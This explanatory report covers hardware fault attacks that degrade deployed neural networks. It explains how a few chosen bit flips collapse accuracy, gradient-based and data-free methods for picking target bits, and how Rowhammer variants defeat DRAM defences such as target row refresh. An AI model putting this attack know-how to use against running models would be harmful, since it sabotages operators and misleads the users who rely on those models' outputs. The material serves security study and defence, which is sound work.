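# Hardware attacks that degrade AI models while they run

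## How do hardware attacks on a running model differ from poisoned data and adversarial inputs?

A hardware attack on an AI model targets the memory or circuits of the machine that runs it, so the training data, the model's file and its inputs can all be sound. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, carried out such an attack on a real machine with an ordinary Intel processor. The machine ran VGG-16, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and the network classified 93.24% of the test pictures correctly before the attack. Another program on the same machine, without administrator rights, then flipped 13 bits in memory. Accuracy fell to 10.82%, about the same as random guessing, although the model's file on disk did not change.

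### Weights, memory and copies

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using learned numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs the network on many examples, measures the error and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference, and every output uses the same stored weights. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, and the large language models behind chatbots have billions.

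A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, commonly 16 or 32 during training. To save memory, many operators run a quantised model, whose weights are stored as small integers, often of 8 bits each, with a common scale. If the scale is 0.01, a stored 50 stands for a weight of 0.5. At 8 bits per weight, VGG-16 takes up 138 megabytes, or a little over 1.1 billion bits, compared with 552 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, without an intended write. Thirteen flips in the 8-bit version of VGG-16 change about one in every 85 million bits.

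During inference, a model's weights sit in DRAM, the working memory of nearly every computer. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and because the charge leaks away, the memory has to refresh it many times a second. Much inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they perform thousands of calculations at once. A GPU usually has its own DRAM. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) distinguishes GDDR memory, which consumer and workstation cards use, from HBM, which appears only in server-class GPUs.

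A running model exists in more than one copy. Besides the file on disk, the operating system keeps a cached copy in main memory so that it doesn't have to read the disk again. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017) reports that both Windows and Linux serve later reads of a file from this cache after the first access. The program that runs the model may hold another copy in its own working memory or on the GPU. Hardware attacks on weights damage one of the copies in memory, and it matters which one. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks on real systems flipped bits in the cached file. The paper's own attack, also on real hardware, targeted the program's working copy.

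### What capability depletion means

Capability depletion lowers a deployed model's performance on ordinary inputs, at worst to the level of guessing or below. The phrase goes back to Yao and colleagues, who wrote of "depleting the intelligence" of neural networks. Researchers more often call this an untargeted bit-flip attack. A bit-flip attack changes chosen bits of a model or of the code that runs it. It is a form of fault injection, which means deliberately causing hardware to store or compute something wrong.

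Yao and colleagues found that after the attack the model put almost every input in the same class, so "guessing" only loosely describes what it does. If all classes are equally common in the test, a constant answer scores the same as random guessing. It scores worse if the favoured class is rare, which may be why a speech-command classifier in their study ended at 3.43% accuracy when random guessing would give 8.33%. Abumandour and colleagues account for this by defining chance accuracy as the score from always predicting the most common class.

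A depleted model, unlike a crashed one, keeps returning answers. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic faults in small devices, notes that an attacker who only wants to stop the system from responding can generally use simpler means, such as cutting the power. Depletion is worth the extra effort only if wrong answers do more harm than no answers, or if the damage goes unnoticed for some time.

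Attackers can also use bit flips to make targeted changes, such as adding a backdoor that causes wrong outputs for selected inputs or making a language model less likely to refuse requests. This report, however, covers untargeted degradation.

### Four ways to make a model fail

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary inserts or modifies training samples, so that the model learns from corrupt data and misbehaves. Adversarial inputs, which it covers under "evasion", are used after training. The attacker alters an input slightly, so that it still resembles the original but the unaltered model gets it wrong. The standard example is a stop sign that a vision system takes for a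 speed limit sign. The taxonomy also covers model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters, for example when a supplier tampers with the model before it reaches the user.

Vassilev and colleagues include no separate entry for runtime hardware faults in their taxonomy, and they leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable, but bit-flip attacks fall on both sides of it. They use hardware methods to damage the model's answers, so a team that checks only one type of taxonomy could miss them.

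| | Data poisoning | Adversarial input | Tampering with the model file | Hardware fault at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before or during training | During use, with each crafted input | After training, before the user loads the file | During use, after loading |
| What changes | Training data and, through it, the weights | Only the input | Weights or code in the file | Bits in memory, or the result of a calculation |
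| Which inputs suffer | Selected ones or all | Only the crafted ones | Selected ones or all | For capability depletion, ordinary inputs in general |
| Access the attacker needs | Influence over the training data | A way to submit inputs | A position in the supply chain or write access to the file | Usually a program on the same machine, physical access or an altered chip |
| What a check of data or file would show | Possibly the bad samples; the file matches the developer's release | Nothing wrong with either | A mismatch, if the developer's original checksum is available | Nothing wrong with the training data or the file on disk |
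| Whether reloading repairs the model | No; it needs retraining or other repair | No; the weights have no damage to repair | No; it needs a clean file | Often, if the machine reads an intact copy and the fault does not recur |

An adversarial input attack affects only the crafted pictures, so the classifier still gives its usual answer for an unaltered photograph. A bit-flip attack that depletes the model's accuracy makes it fail on unaltered photographs too. Yao and colleagues call their attack fundamentally different from adversarial inputs for this reason.

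Data poisoning is closer to a hardware attack than adversarial inputs are. A poisoner can target a few inputs or degrade the whole model, which Vassilev and colleagues class as "availability" poisoning. It differs from a runtime fault in timing. Developers usually validate and test a model before they deploy it, and a model that poisoning had reduced to guessing would be unlikely to pass, whereas a runtime bit flip happens after those tests.

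Flips in DRAM generally do not survive a reboot, as Yao and colleagues note, and the next start reads the weights afresh from disk. Restarting only the program that runs the model is less certain to help. If the attacker damaged only the program's working copy, a restart restores the right weights, at least until the attacker repeats the attack. If the attacker damaged the operating system's cached copy, the restarted program may load the same wrong bits again. The cache also complicates file checks, because a checksum that reads the disk itself will match, while one that reads the file through the cache may not. A more dependable remedy, described by Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) in *FooBaR*, is to check the weights in memory and restore them from secure storage when the check fails.

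### Faults during training

Hardware faults can also occur during training, in which case the categories in the table overlap. The attack works through a machine fault, like a bit-flip attack at inference, but produces a badly trained model, as data poisoning does. Breier and colleagues studied this case using simulated faults and unaltered training data. In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, Cai, Zhang and Yao also simulated bit flips during training, with clean data and a victim who controlled the whole training procedure. Both groups planted backdoors in the model and did not try to degrade its general performance. In the five configurations that Cai and colleagues tested, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.6% on average.

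A bit flip at inference is temporary, but a flip during training can pass into the weights that the developer saves, so that reloading the file also reloads the damage. A checksum doesn't detect this damage because the developer computes it from the weights produced by the faulty run.

It is unclear whether an attacker could degrade a model by causing hardware errors during training, because later updates can undo an earlier error. Some evidence comes from accidental silent data corruption, in which a system uses wrong data without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists cosmic radiation, manufacturing defects that escape testing and worn-out silicon among the causes. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that one such event occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

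Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud company's checks because they miscomputed, with faults that had arisen on their own. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using software that kept the order of operations the same so that any difference had to come from the hardware. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average, while others showed no errors in that test. The errors distorted the gradient, the signal that tells training which way to move each weight, by at most about 5% of its size in any step. In longer training runs, the loss, the usual measure of a model's error, stayed close to that of the healthy machine, although the weights drifted away. During fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a finished model, the loss suddenly spiked on a few machines, and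 in some cases the weights were useless afterwards.

*TrainSDC* (2026) adds a controlled version of the experiment, inserting faults into a language model's calculations during training. The effects of some faults faded, others did lasting damage, and frequent faults could stop an unprotected run from converging. Depletion during training is therefore possible, but it looks like the poorer choice for an attacker, because a developer who watches the error curve and tests the result has several chances to catch a ruined model before anyone relies on it.

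### What access the attacker needs

A hardware attack can succeed without network access because the fault itself requires no query or connection to the model. An air gap, which keeps a machine off outside networks, therefore does not rule out such an attack. However, someone still has to bring the cause of the fault to the machine, which is often the hard part.

Most experiments assume a co-located attacker, meaning someone who can run an ordinary program on the machine or GPU that runs the model. The obvious way to get this access is to rent a share of the machine, since cloud companies routinely place several customers on the same hardware. The program then uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory cells by rapidly and repeatedly activating nearby rows. Yao and colleagues assumed an up-to-date operating system that keeps programs apart, and an attacker who had no administrator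 rights and could read the model's file but not write to it. Lin and colleagues assumed that customers take turns on one GPU and that its error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory repair or detect a limited number of flips, is switched off. On a machine that runs only its owner's software, the attacker would first have to get a program onto it, and anyone who can do that may well have easier ways to cause harm.

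An attacker with access to the machine may also need to know the model. Yao and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the weights, noting that many services run publicly available models. The attack by Abumandour and colleagues requires only the architecture. An attacker might learn the architecture by observing the machine from another program running on it or by sending queries to the model, so some attacks would use the model's interface, though only in preparation.

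Attackers with physical access have other methods. *BARE-AI* (2026) lists disturbances of the supply voltage or clock signal, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. Breier and colleagues put the cost of equipment for voltage or clock faults below $100, while focused X-ray beams require very expensive devices, experienced staff and complete control of the target. An altered chip would already contain the cause of the fault when it arrived, but someone would have had to tamper with its design or manufacture.

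An attacker can sometimes carry out a hardware attack over a network. Tatar, Konoth and colleagues (2018), in *Throwhammer*, flipped bits in a remote machine just by sending it packets over the kind of fast network used in data centres. Lipp, Gruss and colleagues (2018), in *Nethammer*, independently flipped bits over a network with no attacker code on the target, and saw up to 10,000 flips an hour on real hardware. Neither group attacked an AI model. Lipp and colleagues could not choose where the flips landed, a serious handicap because most attacks on models depend on hitting particular places. The survey *Understanding Rowhammer Attacks through the Lens of a Unified Reference Framework* (2019) judges remote attacks in general more constrained and harder to carry out than local ones.

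## Why can a few wrong bits ruin a neural network?

Most attacks on models have to hit particular bits because a neural network can lose many of its weights without much harm. Researchers long took this as evidence that networks degrade gracefully, with accuracy falling gradually as damage builds up. In an early example, *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) wanted to make networks smaller. They trained a network with 2,578 weights to read handwritten digits from postal codes, then estimated how much its error would rise if they set each weight to zero. For a weight u, the estimate was ½hu², where h measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight moves away from its trained value. They deleted the weights with the lowest estimates and retrained the rest. With about 60% of the weights gone, the network performed almost as well as before.

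Developers now routinely shrink models this way, a technique called pruning. But the network's tolerance depended on which weights it lost. When Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights at random instead, the error rose too steeply to plot on the same scale.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested what they describe as a widespread belief that this resilience makes it hard for an attacker to do much harm by corrupting weights. They used software to flip one bit at a time in 19 image classifiers. In eight small models that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight and measured the accuracy after each flip. The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for VGG-16, so in larger models they tried only the most harmful kinds of bit, and in the largest they also sampled 20,000 weights at random. They measured damage as the relative accuracy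 drop, the share of the original accuracy that a model loses, and counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits caused a drop above 0.1.

In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable, and in the other, 99% were. Every model also had at least one weight in which flipping one bit destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with graceful degradation, and they are mostly due to how computers store numbers.

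### What one flip does to a number

Hong and colleagues' models stored their weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The 16-bit kind has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and its value is normally ±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 15). The number 0.5 equals 1.0 × 2^−1, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the number to 1.0 × 2^15, or 32,768.

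In the usual encoding of a quantised model's 8-bit integers, the top bit, or sign bit, counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101, so flipping its sign bit changes it to −128 + 5 = −123.

| Stored number | Bit that flips | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 as 16-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| | Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| | Sign bit | −0.5 |
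| | Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| 5 as an 8-bit integer | Sign bit | −123 |
| | Bit worth 64 | 69 |
| | Lowest bit | 4 |

Most trained weights are between -1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0. In FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping that bit to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. The 32-bit format and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, have eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

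Hong and colleagues found that nearly all the harmful flips were in the exponent. In the five models where they recorded the direction, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight, at worst to almost zero, which is much like pruning it.

A bit flip can change an 8-bit integer weight much less than a floating-point one. According to *SANAI* (2026), flipping the bit worth 2^j shifts the stored integer by 2^j, and flipping the sign bit shifts the weight by half its range. Developers usually choose the scale so that the largest weight is near 127, so the worst flip changes a weight by about as much as the largest weight in its group. That can still be enough to make the network's output wrong. In an example from *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one flip in the output layer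 does this by changing a weight from 85 to −43.

One flipped bit is rarely enough to ruin a quantised model, though. An attacker who targets the weights usually needs several flips whose effects add up. When Hong and colleagues converted LeNet-5, a small digit reader, to 8-bit integers, they found no vulnerable weights, compared with 49% in the floating-point version.

### How the error spreads

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If a bit flip changes one weight by Δw, the sum changes by Δw × x, where x is that weight's input. The same flip therefore does more damage when that input is large, and none when it is zero.

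Suppose a neuron has three inputs, all equal to 1, and the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Its output is 0.4. If a flipped bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, the output becomes 32,767.9, and the other two weights barely affect it. The next layer multiplies this huge value by its own fixed weights, so its outputs depend mainly on those weights and hardly on the picture. This may be why the model that Yao and colleagues attacked put almost every picture in the same class.

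After each sum, many image networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a flip makes a weight hugely negative, the sum usually becomes negative too and ReLU sets it to zero, so the network loses one neuron's output but keeps working. Hong and colleagues use this to explain why only about half the weights, mostly positive ones, were vulnerable. When they swapped ReLU for PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. Doubling the width of the layers hardly changed the share. Dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points.

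In image networks, each layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the whole picture. One wrong weight therefore distorts an entire map of values, and the next layer mixes that map into all its own outputs. Whether the error then fades, adds up or grows depends on the network. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of random bit flips, traces the outcome to the number format, the number of inputs per neuron, the share of zero weights, any limits on the neurons' outputs, and the depth of the network.

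An error in an early layer has more layers in which to grow. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested this in *Bit-Flip Attack* on a ten-class VGG-16, again with simulated flips. Twenty chosen flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10.06%, about the level of guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. They warn against generalising too far, because the most harmful bits in ResNets, a family of image networks with connections that skip layers, were spread fairly evenly through the network.

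### Random flips and chosen flips

The harm from random bit flips depends heavily on the number format. For VGG-16 in 32-bit floating point, Hong and colleagues estimated that a single random flip has at least a 1.32% chance of reducing the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. At that rate, 100 independent random flips would have about a 74% chance of including at least one that harmful.

They also simulated an attacker who could cause bit flips but not aim them, using records of the flips that other researchers had produced in 12 memory setups. They ran 25 trials per setup. On average 15.6 of the 25 succeeded, ranging from 24 in the setup most prone to flips to one in the least prone. That one success came from a single flip, which caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.9992. Only 6 of the 300 trials crashed the program.

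Quantised models withstand random flips much better. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a test with photographs in 1,000 classes. Yao and colleagues likewise found that an 8-bit ResNet-20, a smaller network, tolerated random flips well. But when Rakin and colleagues chose the bits carefully, 13 flips among 93 million bits took ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would score. Other networks needed similar numbers:

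| Network, with 8-bit weights | Bits that store the weights | Accuracy before quantisation and attack | Chosen flips needed (median of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.6% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.8% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.3% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 76.2% | 11 |

Larger ResNets did not need more flips. When Rakin and colleagues stored the weights of four smaller ResNets in 4, 6 or 8 bits, they found no clear relation between precision and the number of flips needed.

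Random bit flips do little damage because the sensitive bits are rare. *SANAI* scored every weight in a ResNet-18 by how much damage an attack on it could do, and found the damage concentrated in the top 1% of weights. A hundred random flips among tens of millions of bits will probably miss the most sensitive ones.

With enough random flips, however, even a quantised model sometimes collapses. In *Rotated Robustness*, a paper that proposes a defence, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 simulated trials on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. In each trial they flipped bits at random in the main 8-bit weights, at a rate of 3 in every 10,000. They measured the damage by perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A perplexity of 100 roughly corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely words. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials,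 but it passed 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

In a model of this size, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means roughly 200,000 flips per trial, so the result doesn't show that a handful of random flips is dangerous. But when Liu and Chen narrowed down the set of flipped bits in several of the failed trials, they found single bits that could wreck the model on their own. The weights containing those bits all multiplied the same internal value, which reached about 6 when its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. By the formula Δw × x, a flip in one of those weights has around 30 times the usual effect or more.

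If a single critical bit caused each failure, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply only about 180 critical bits in the whole model. This estimate is rough because Liu and Chen traced only some of the failures, but it suggests how a model can survive most random damage and still have a few bits that can make it fail.

### How an attacker finds the worst bits

Trying every combination of 13 bits among 93 million is impossible. Rakin and colleagues instead developed progressive bit search, which builds up the set one flip at a time. It uses the same gradient that guides training, which gives how fast the loss rises as a weight increases, but the attacker looks for flips that raise the loss. For each possible flip, the estimate is:

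change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

Take a layer with three 8-bit weights and a scale of 0.01, so that a stored 20 stands for 0.2. The best flip for each weight is:

| Weight | Stored integer | Gradient | Best flip | Change in weight | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −0.5 | Sign bit: 20 becomes −108 | −1.28 | +0.64 |
| B | −100 | 0.1 | Sign bit: −100 becomes 28 | +1.28 | +0.128 |
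| C | 20 | 0.9 | Bit worth 64: 20 becomes 84 | +0.64 | +0.576 |

The search picks the sign bit of weight A. Weight C has the steepest gradient, but flipping its sign bit would lower the weight by 1.28 and reduce the estimated loss by 1.152, which would help the model. The most damaging flip available in C is its next bit, which changes the weight by half as much. The best target depends on a weight's current bits as well as its gradient.

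These estimates treat the loss as a straight line. That works for tiny changes, but a sign flip is a large one, so the search also tests its best candidates. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker runs the model on a small batch of inputs and computes the gradients.
2. In each layer, the attacker finds the bit with the highest estimate, flips it, measures the actual loss and flips it back.
3. The attacker compares the layers and keeps the one flip that raised the loss most.
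4. The attacker computes new gradients for the damaged model and starts again, until accuracy is down to guessing.

The search takes little computation. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers with weights, so 13 rounds take fewer than 300 test runs. Rakin and colleagues used 256 pictures for the ImageNet models, though as few as 16 worked on ResNet-18. They didn't need to know what the pictures showed, because the search treats the intact model's answers as correct.

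Because the search never reconsiders an earlier choice, it may not find the smallest set of flips. Its results also vary with the pictures used, so five runs on an 8-bit ResNet-20 needed between 7 and 17 flips. For ResNet-18, 13 flips were enough, but a different method might need fewer.

### How much the attacker has to know

Progressive bit search requires white-box access to the model and a batch of suitable inputs. These requirements are easy to meet for an openly published model, since anyone can download the weights and run the search on another machine. A company's private model is harder to search, so researchers have looked for attacks that need less information.

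In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) assume an attacker who can read and change the stored weights but has no data and cannot run the model. Their method flips the sign bits of the largest weights in the first ten layers.

*Optimal Brain Damage* estimates how much changing a weight would harm a network, in order to find weights that can be safely deleted. An attacker can use the same estimate to find the most harmful changes. The estimated damage is half of h times the square of the change, where h is the second derivative of the network's loss with respect to that weight. Deleting a floating-point weight u changes it by −u, while flipping its sign changes it by −2u, so a sign flip does about 2hu² of damage, four times as much as deletion. If h is similar across a layer, the largest weights are the best targets. The formula assumes small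 changes, so it is better for choosing weights than for predicting the damage. It also doesn't apply directly to 8-bit integers in two's complement, the usual encoding, where flipping the sign bit changes a weight by 128 steps regardless of its size.

In some networks, a weight's size alone is a poor guide to how much damage flipping its sign will do. ShuffleNetV2, an image network, has its largest weights in its later layers. Flipping the signs of the five largest weights in the whole network reduced accuracy by only 0.39%, while a single flip in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. Galil and colleagues explain that early kernels detect basic features, such as edges, that all later layers depend on. They also allow only one flip per kernel, because a second flip can partly cancel the first.

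They tested the method on 48 ImageNet models, simulating the flips in software. After ten flips, 43 of the models lost more than 60% of their accuracy, and ResNet-50 lost 99.8% after two. By contrast, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits did no consistent harm to many of the models. The attack also worked on models that locate objects in pictures. One flip in Mask R-CNN reduced its score for drawing boxes around objects from 0.38 to 0.01. In one example, a version of that model still outlined a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label.

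Galil and colleagues' results conflict with Hong and colleagues' view that flipping a sign bit cannot do severe damage because it changes a typical weight by at most 2. Galil and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point, because Hong and colleagues tested only the top exponent bit in the large ImageNet models and so could not have found the few sign bits that matter there.

A second version of the method runs the model once on random noise and uses the gradients to refine its choice of bits. On an 8-bit ResNet-50, it destroyed 99.4% of the accuracy with one flip, whereas Rakin and colleagues had needed 11. The version that never runs the model needed eight flips for a similar result. An attacker without real pictures can sometimes do better than one who has them, which confirms that progressive bit search can miss the most damaging bits.

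CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, requires knowledge of a model's architecture but not its weight values. It exploits the numbers that a quantised model stores in more than 8 bits. Image networks often keep their biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, as 32-bit integers. Flipping one of the upper bits changes the bias by far more than 128 steps, which can push the neuron's output to its limit. Because the network adds the same bias for every image, the error appears for every input.

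In tests on six image and audio networks, a random bit flip in a typical group of biases caused a squared change in the model's final scores 65 to 12,000 times as large as a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights did. In ResNet-18, the median bias flip altered 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth and reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points. The median flip in an 8-bit weight altered 1% of them by that much and did not reduce accuracy.

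This also helps explain why quantised models had looked robust. The 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits in these networks, so random flips nearly always land in them. In five of the six networks, 64 random flips left the median accuracy almost unchanged. Hong and colleagues had converted the parameters in all layers of their quantised LeNet-5 to 8-bit integers, which may have removed the weak spot that many models in use still have.

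An attacker who knows a model's architecture knows which parts hold the biases, and almost any bit in those parts is a suitable target. In simulation, CoarseHammer flipped random bits there and reduced each of the six networks to chance accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs, using no more than 32 flips. ResNet-50 was the hardest to disrupt, with a median of 14 flips in successful runs.

An attack that doesn't need to flip exact bits has a large advantage, because only certain cells in real memory chips can flip. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory in which just one bit in 100 million could flip. CoarseHammer still reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search, Yao and colleagues' method and an attack given 90% of the weight bits never did. The gap is partly due to this strict definition of success. When the researchers counted any 10% loss of accuracy as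 a success, Yao and colleagues' method did better in 4 of the 24 combinations of network and memory tested. In the real-hardware version of the attack, ResNet-50's median accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6% on a ten-class test.

Storing the weights at even lower precision did not stop the attack, because the biases stayed at 32 bits. With 4-bit and 6-bit weights, the accuracy of two ResNets still fell to chance level in at least 94.6% of simulated runs.

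Changing the weights through further training did not stop the attack. It makes a list of bits from progressive bit search out of date, but the biases stay where they are. Abumandour and colleagues simulated an owner who kept training each network for 50 passes through the data while an attacker flipped up to four bits per pass. Four of the six networks reached chance accuracy in every run. In the other two, training repaired some of the damage between flips, but average accuracy still fell from about 95% to 16.4% in ResNet-18 and from about 96% to 24.6% in ResNet-50.

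## How can a program flip bits in memory it may not write to?

In a simulated attack, the researcher's own software overwrites the weight. An attacker's program on a shared machine can't do that, because the operating system gives each program its own memory and the processor blocks writes to any other program's. Rowhammer avoids this restriction because the attacking program only reads memory it is allowed to read. It reads that memory repeatedly, fast enough that nearby cells, which may belong to another program, lose their contents.

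### How reading one row drains another

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. A charged capacitor stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others. A cell can keep its value for milliseconds to hours before too much charge leaks away (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting RowHammer*). The memory controller, which manages traffic between processor and memory, therefore refreshes every cell at a fixed interval, typically 32 or 64 milliseconds. A refresh reads the cell and restores its charge.

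The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any cell in it. Each activation copies the row's contents into a buffer and causes a little electrical interference, which makes cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. A few activations do no harm, but many thousands between two refreshes can drain a weak cell so far that the chip misreads it. The next refresh then restores the wrong value at full strength, and the bit stays wrong until something writes to it again. Because the interference drains charge, a weak cell normally flips in only one direction.

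A program has plenty of time to do this between refreshes. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) reports that most memory modules need about 45 nanoseconds per activation, which allows about 1.4 million activations in 64 milliseconds.

The first thorough study of Rowhammer, published in 2014, found bit flips in about 85% of the modules it tested. These were DDR3, then the usual memory in PCs. Engineers initially treated the effect as a reliability problem, but within a year security researchers had used it to take control of a computer.

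### Why newer memory flips more easily

A chip's activation threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit. Kim and colleagues measured it on 1,580 chips with the Rowhammer defences switched off. They used the most effective method, hammering the rows on both sides of a target row, and counted the activations of each hammered row.

| Memory type | Older chips: activations per hammered row | Newer chips: activations per hammered row | Newer chips: total for both rows |
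|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 69,200 | 22,400 | 44,800 |
| DDR4, its successor in PCs and servers | 17,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones | 16,800 | 4,800 | 9,600 |

The often-quoted DDR3 threshold of about 139,000 activations to flip a bit is a total across two rows, so it is consistent with the 69,200 per row in the table. The weakest LPDDR4 chip needed a total of 9,600, about a fourteenth as many, which take less than half a millisecond at 45 nanoseconds each.

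Thresholds fell because manufacturers fit more memory on a chip by making the cells smaller and packing them closer together. Smaller cells hold less charge, and closer rows interfere with each other more. The trend has probably continued in DDR5, the current generation, but the published figures are rough. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) gives a speculative threshold of around 500, while *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) assumes 3,000 for hammering from both sides.

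### How decoy rows defeated target row refresh

Computer makers first responded by doubling the refresh rate, which gives an attacker less time between refreshes. This uses more energy and delays normal memory traffic, and Frigo and colleagues point out that it did not stop the attacks. Memory manufacturers then introduced target row refresh (TRR), in which a circuit looks for heavily used rows and recharges their neighbours early. They advertised DDR4 modules with TRR as free of Rowhammer, but did not publish how TRR worked.

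Frigo and colleagues tried the known forms of Rowhammer on 42 recent DDR4 modules and got no flips, so the claim at first seemed to hold. They then used a custom memory controller to examine two modules and found that the circuit could track only a few rows at a time. In one module the limit was four rows, and the chip could recharge only one endangered row at each refresh.

An attacker can exceed that limit by hammering additional rows as decoys. The circuit then misses some of the hammered rows, and their neighbours get no early recharge. All the hammered rows share the activations available between two refreshes, which limits the number of decoys. As thresholds have fallen, each row needs fewer activations, so an attacker can now use more decoys.

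Frigo and colleagues built a tool that searched for effective combinations on ordinary computers. It flipped bits in 13 of the 42 modules, including some from each of the three major manufacturers, and in 5 of 13 phones. The other 29 modules may still have been vulnerable. Blacksmith, a later tool that varied how often it activated each row, bypassed TRR on every DDR4 device its developers tested.

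DDR5 was harder to attack. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that DDR5's version of TRR has far fewer gaps, spread over many refresh intervals. An attack has to stay in sync with thousands of refreshes, and earlier methods fell out of sync. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 devices tested. On a standard PC with default settings, it gave an ordinary program full control in as little as 109 seconds.

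All 15 devices came from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, so the experiment doesn't show how other manufacturers' memory would perform. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that the chips date from 2021 to 2024, that their built-in error correction did not stop the attack, and that owners cannot update memory already in use. Google, which took part in the work, says in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that current defences make attacks harder but not impossible.

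So far the danger appears confined to laboratories. In *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, a Russian news report from late October, Antipov (2026) says the processor maker AMD slowed DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer, although no real incidents had occurred.

Marazzi and colleagues did not attack an AI model. An attacker with full control of a machine could overwrite the model's weights directly, so flipping their bits one by one makes sense mainly when the attacker cannot gain that control. Yao and colleagues assumed such a case in *DeepHammer*, where the operating system protects its own critical data against Rowhammer but not the model's weights.

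### The three tasks in DeepHammer

Yao and colleagues ran their models on a desktop PC with DDR3 memory. The attacker had to learn which memory cells can flip, find weight bits that would harm the model if flipped and can be matched with such cells, and then flip exactly those bits.

For the first task, the attacker's program hammers its own memory and records which cells flip and in which direction. Yao and colleagues found about 600,000 flippable cells in a 4-gigabyte module, or roughly one in 57,000. Their positions differ even between modules from the same maker, so the attacker has to map them on the target machine. Testing each of the module's 16 sections took about five hours, so the whole module would take more than three days, although testing a sample can be enough.

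The second task is a modified version of Rakin and colleagues' gradient-based search. It skips any bit the attacker can't match with a memory cell that flips in the right direction. The search took about two minutes per set of bits, and an attacker can run it in advance on another computer.

The third task is to get the operating system to place the relevant parts of the model over the chosen cells, then hammer the neighbouring rows. More than 60% of the vulnerable memory blocks contained at least two flippable cells, so imprecise hammering would often change other weights too.

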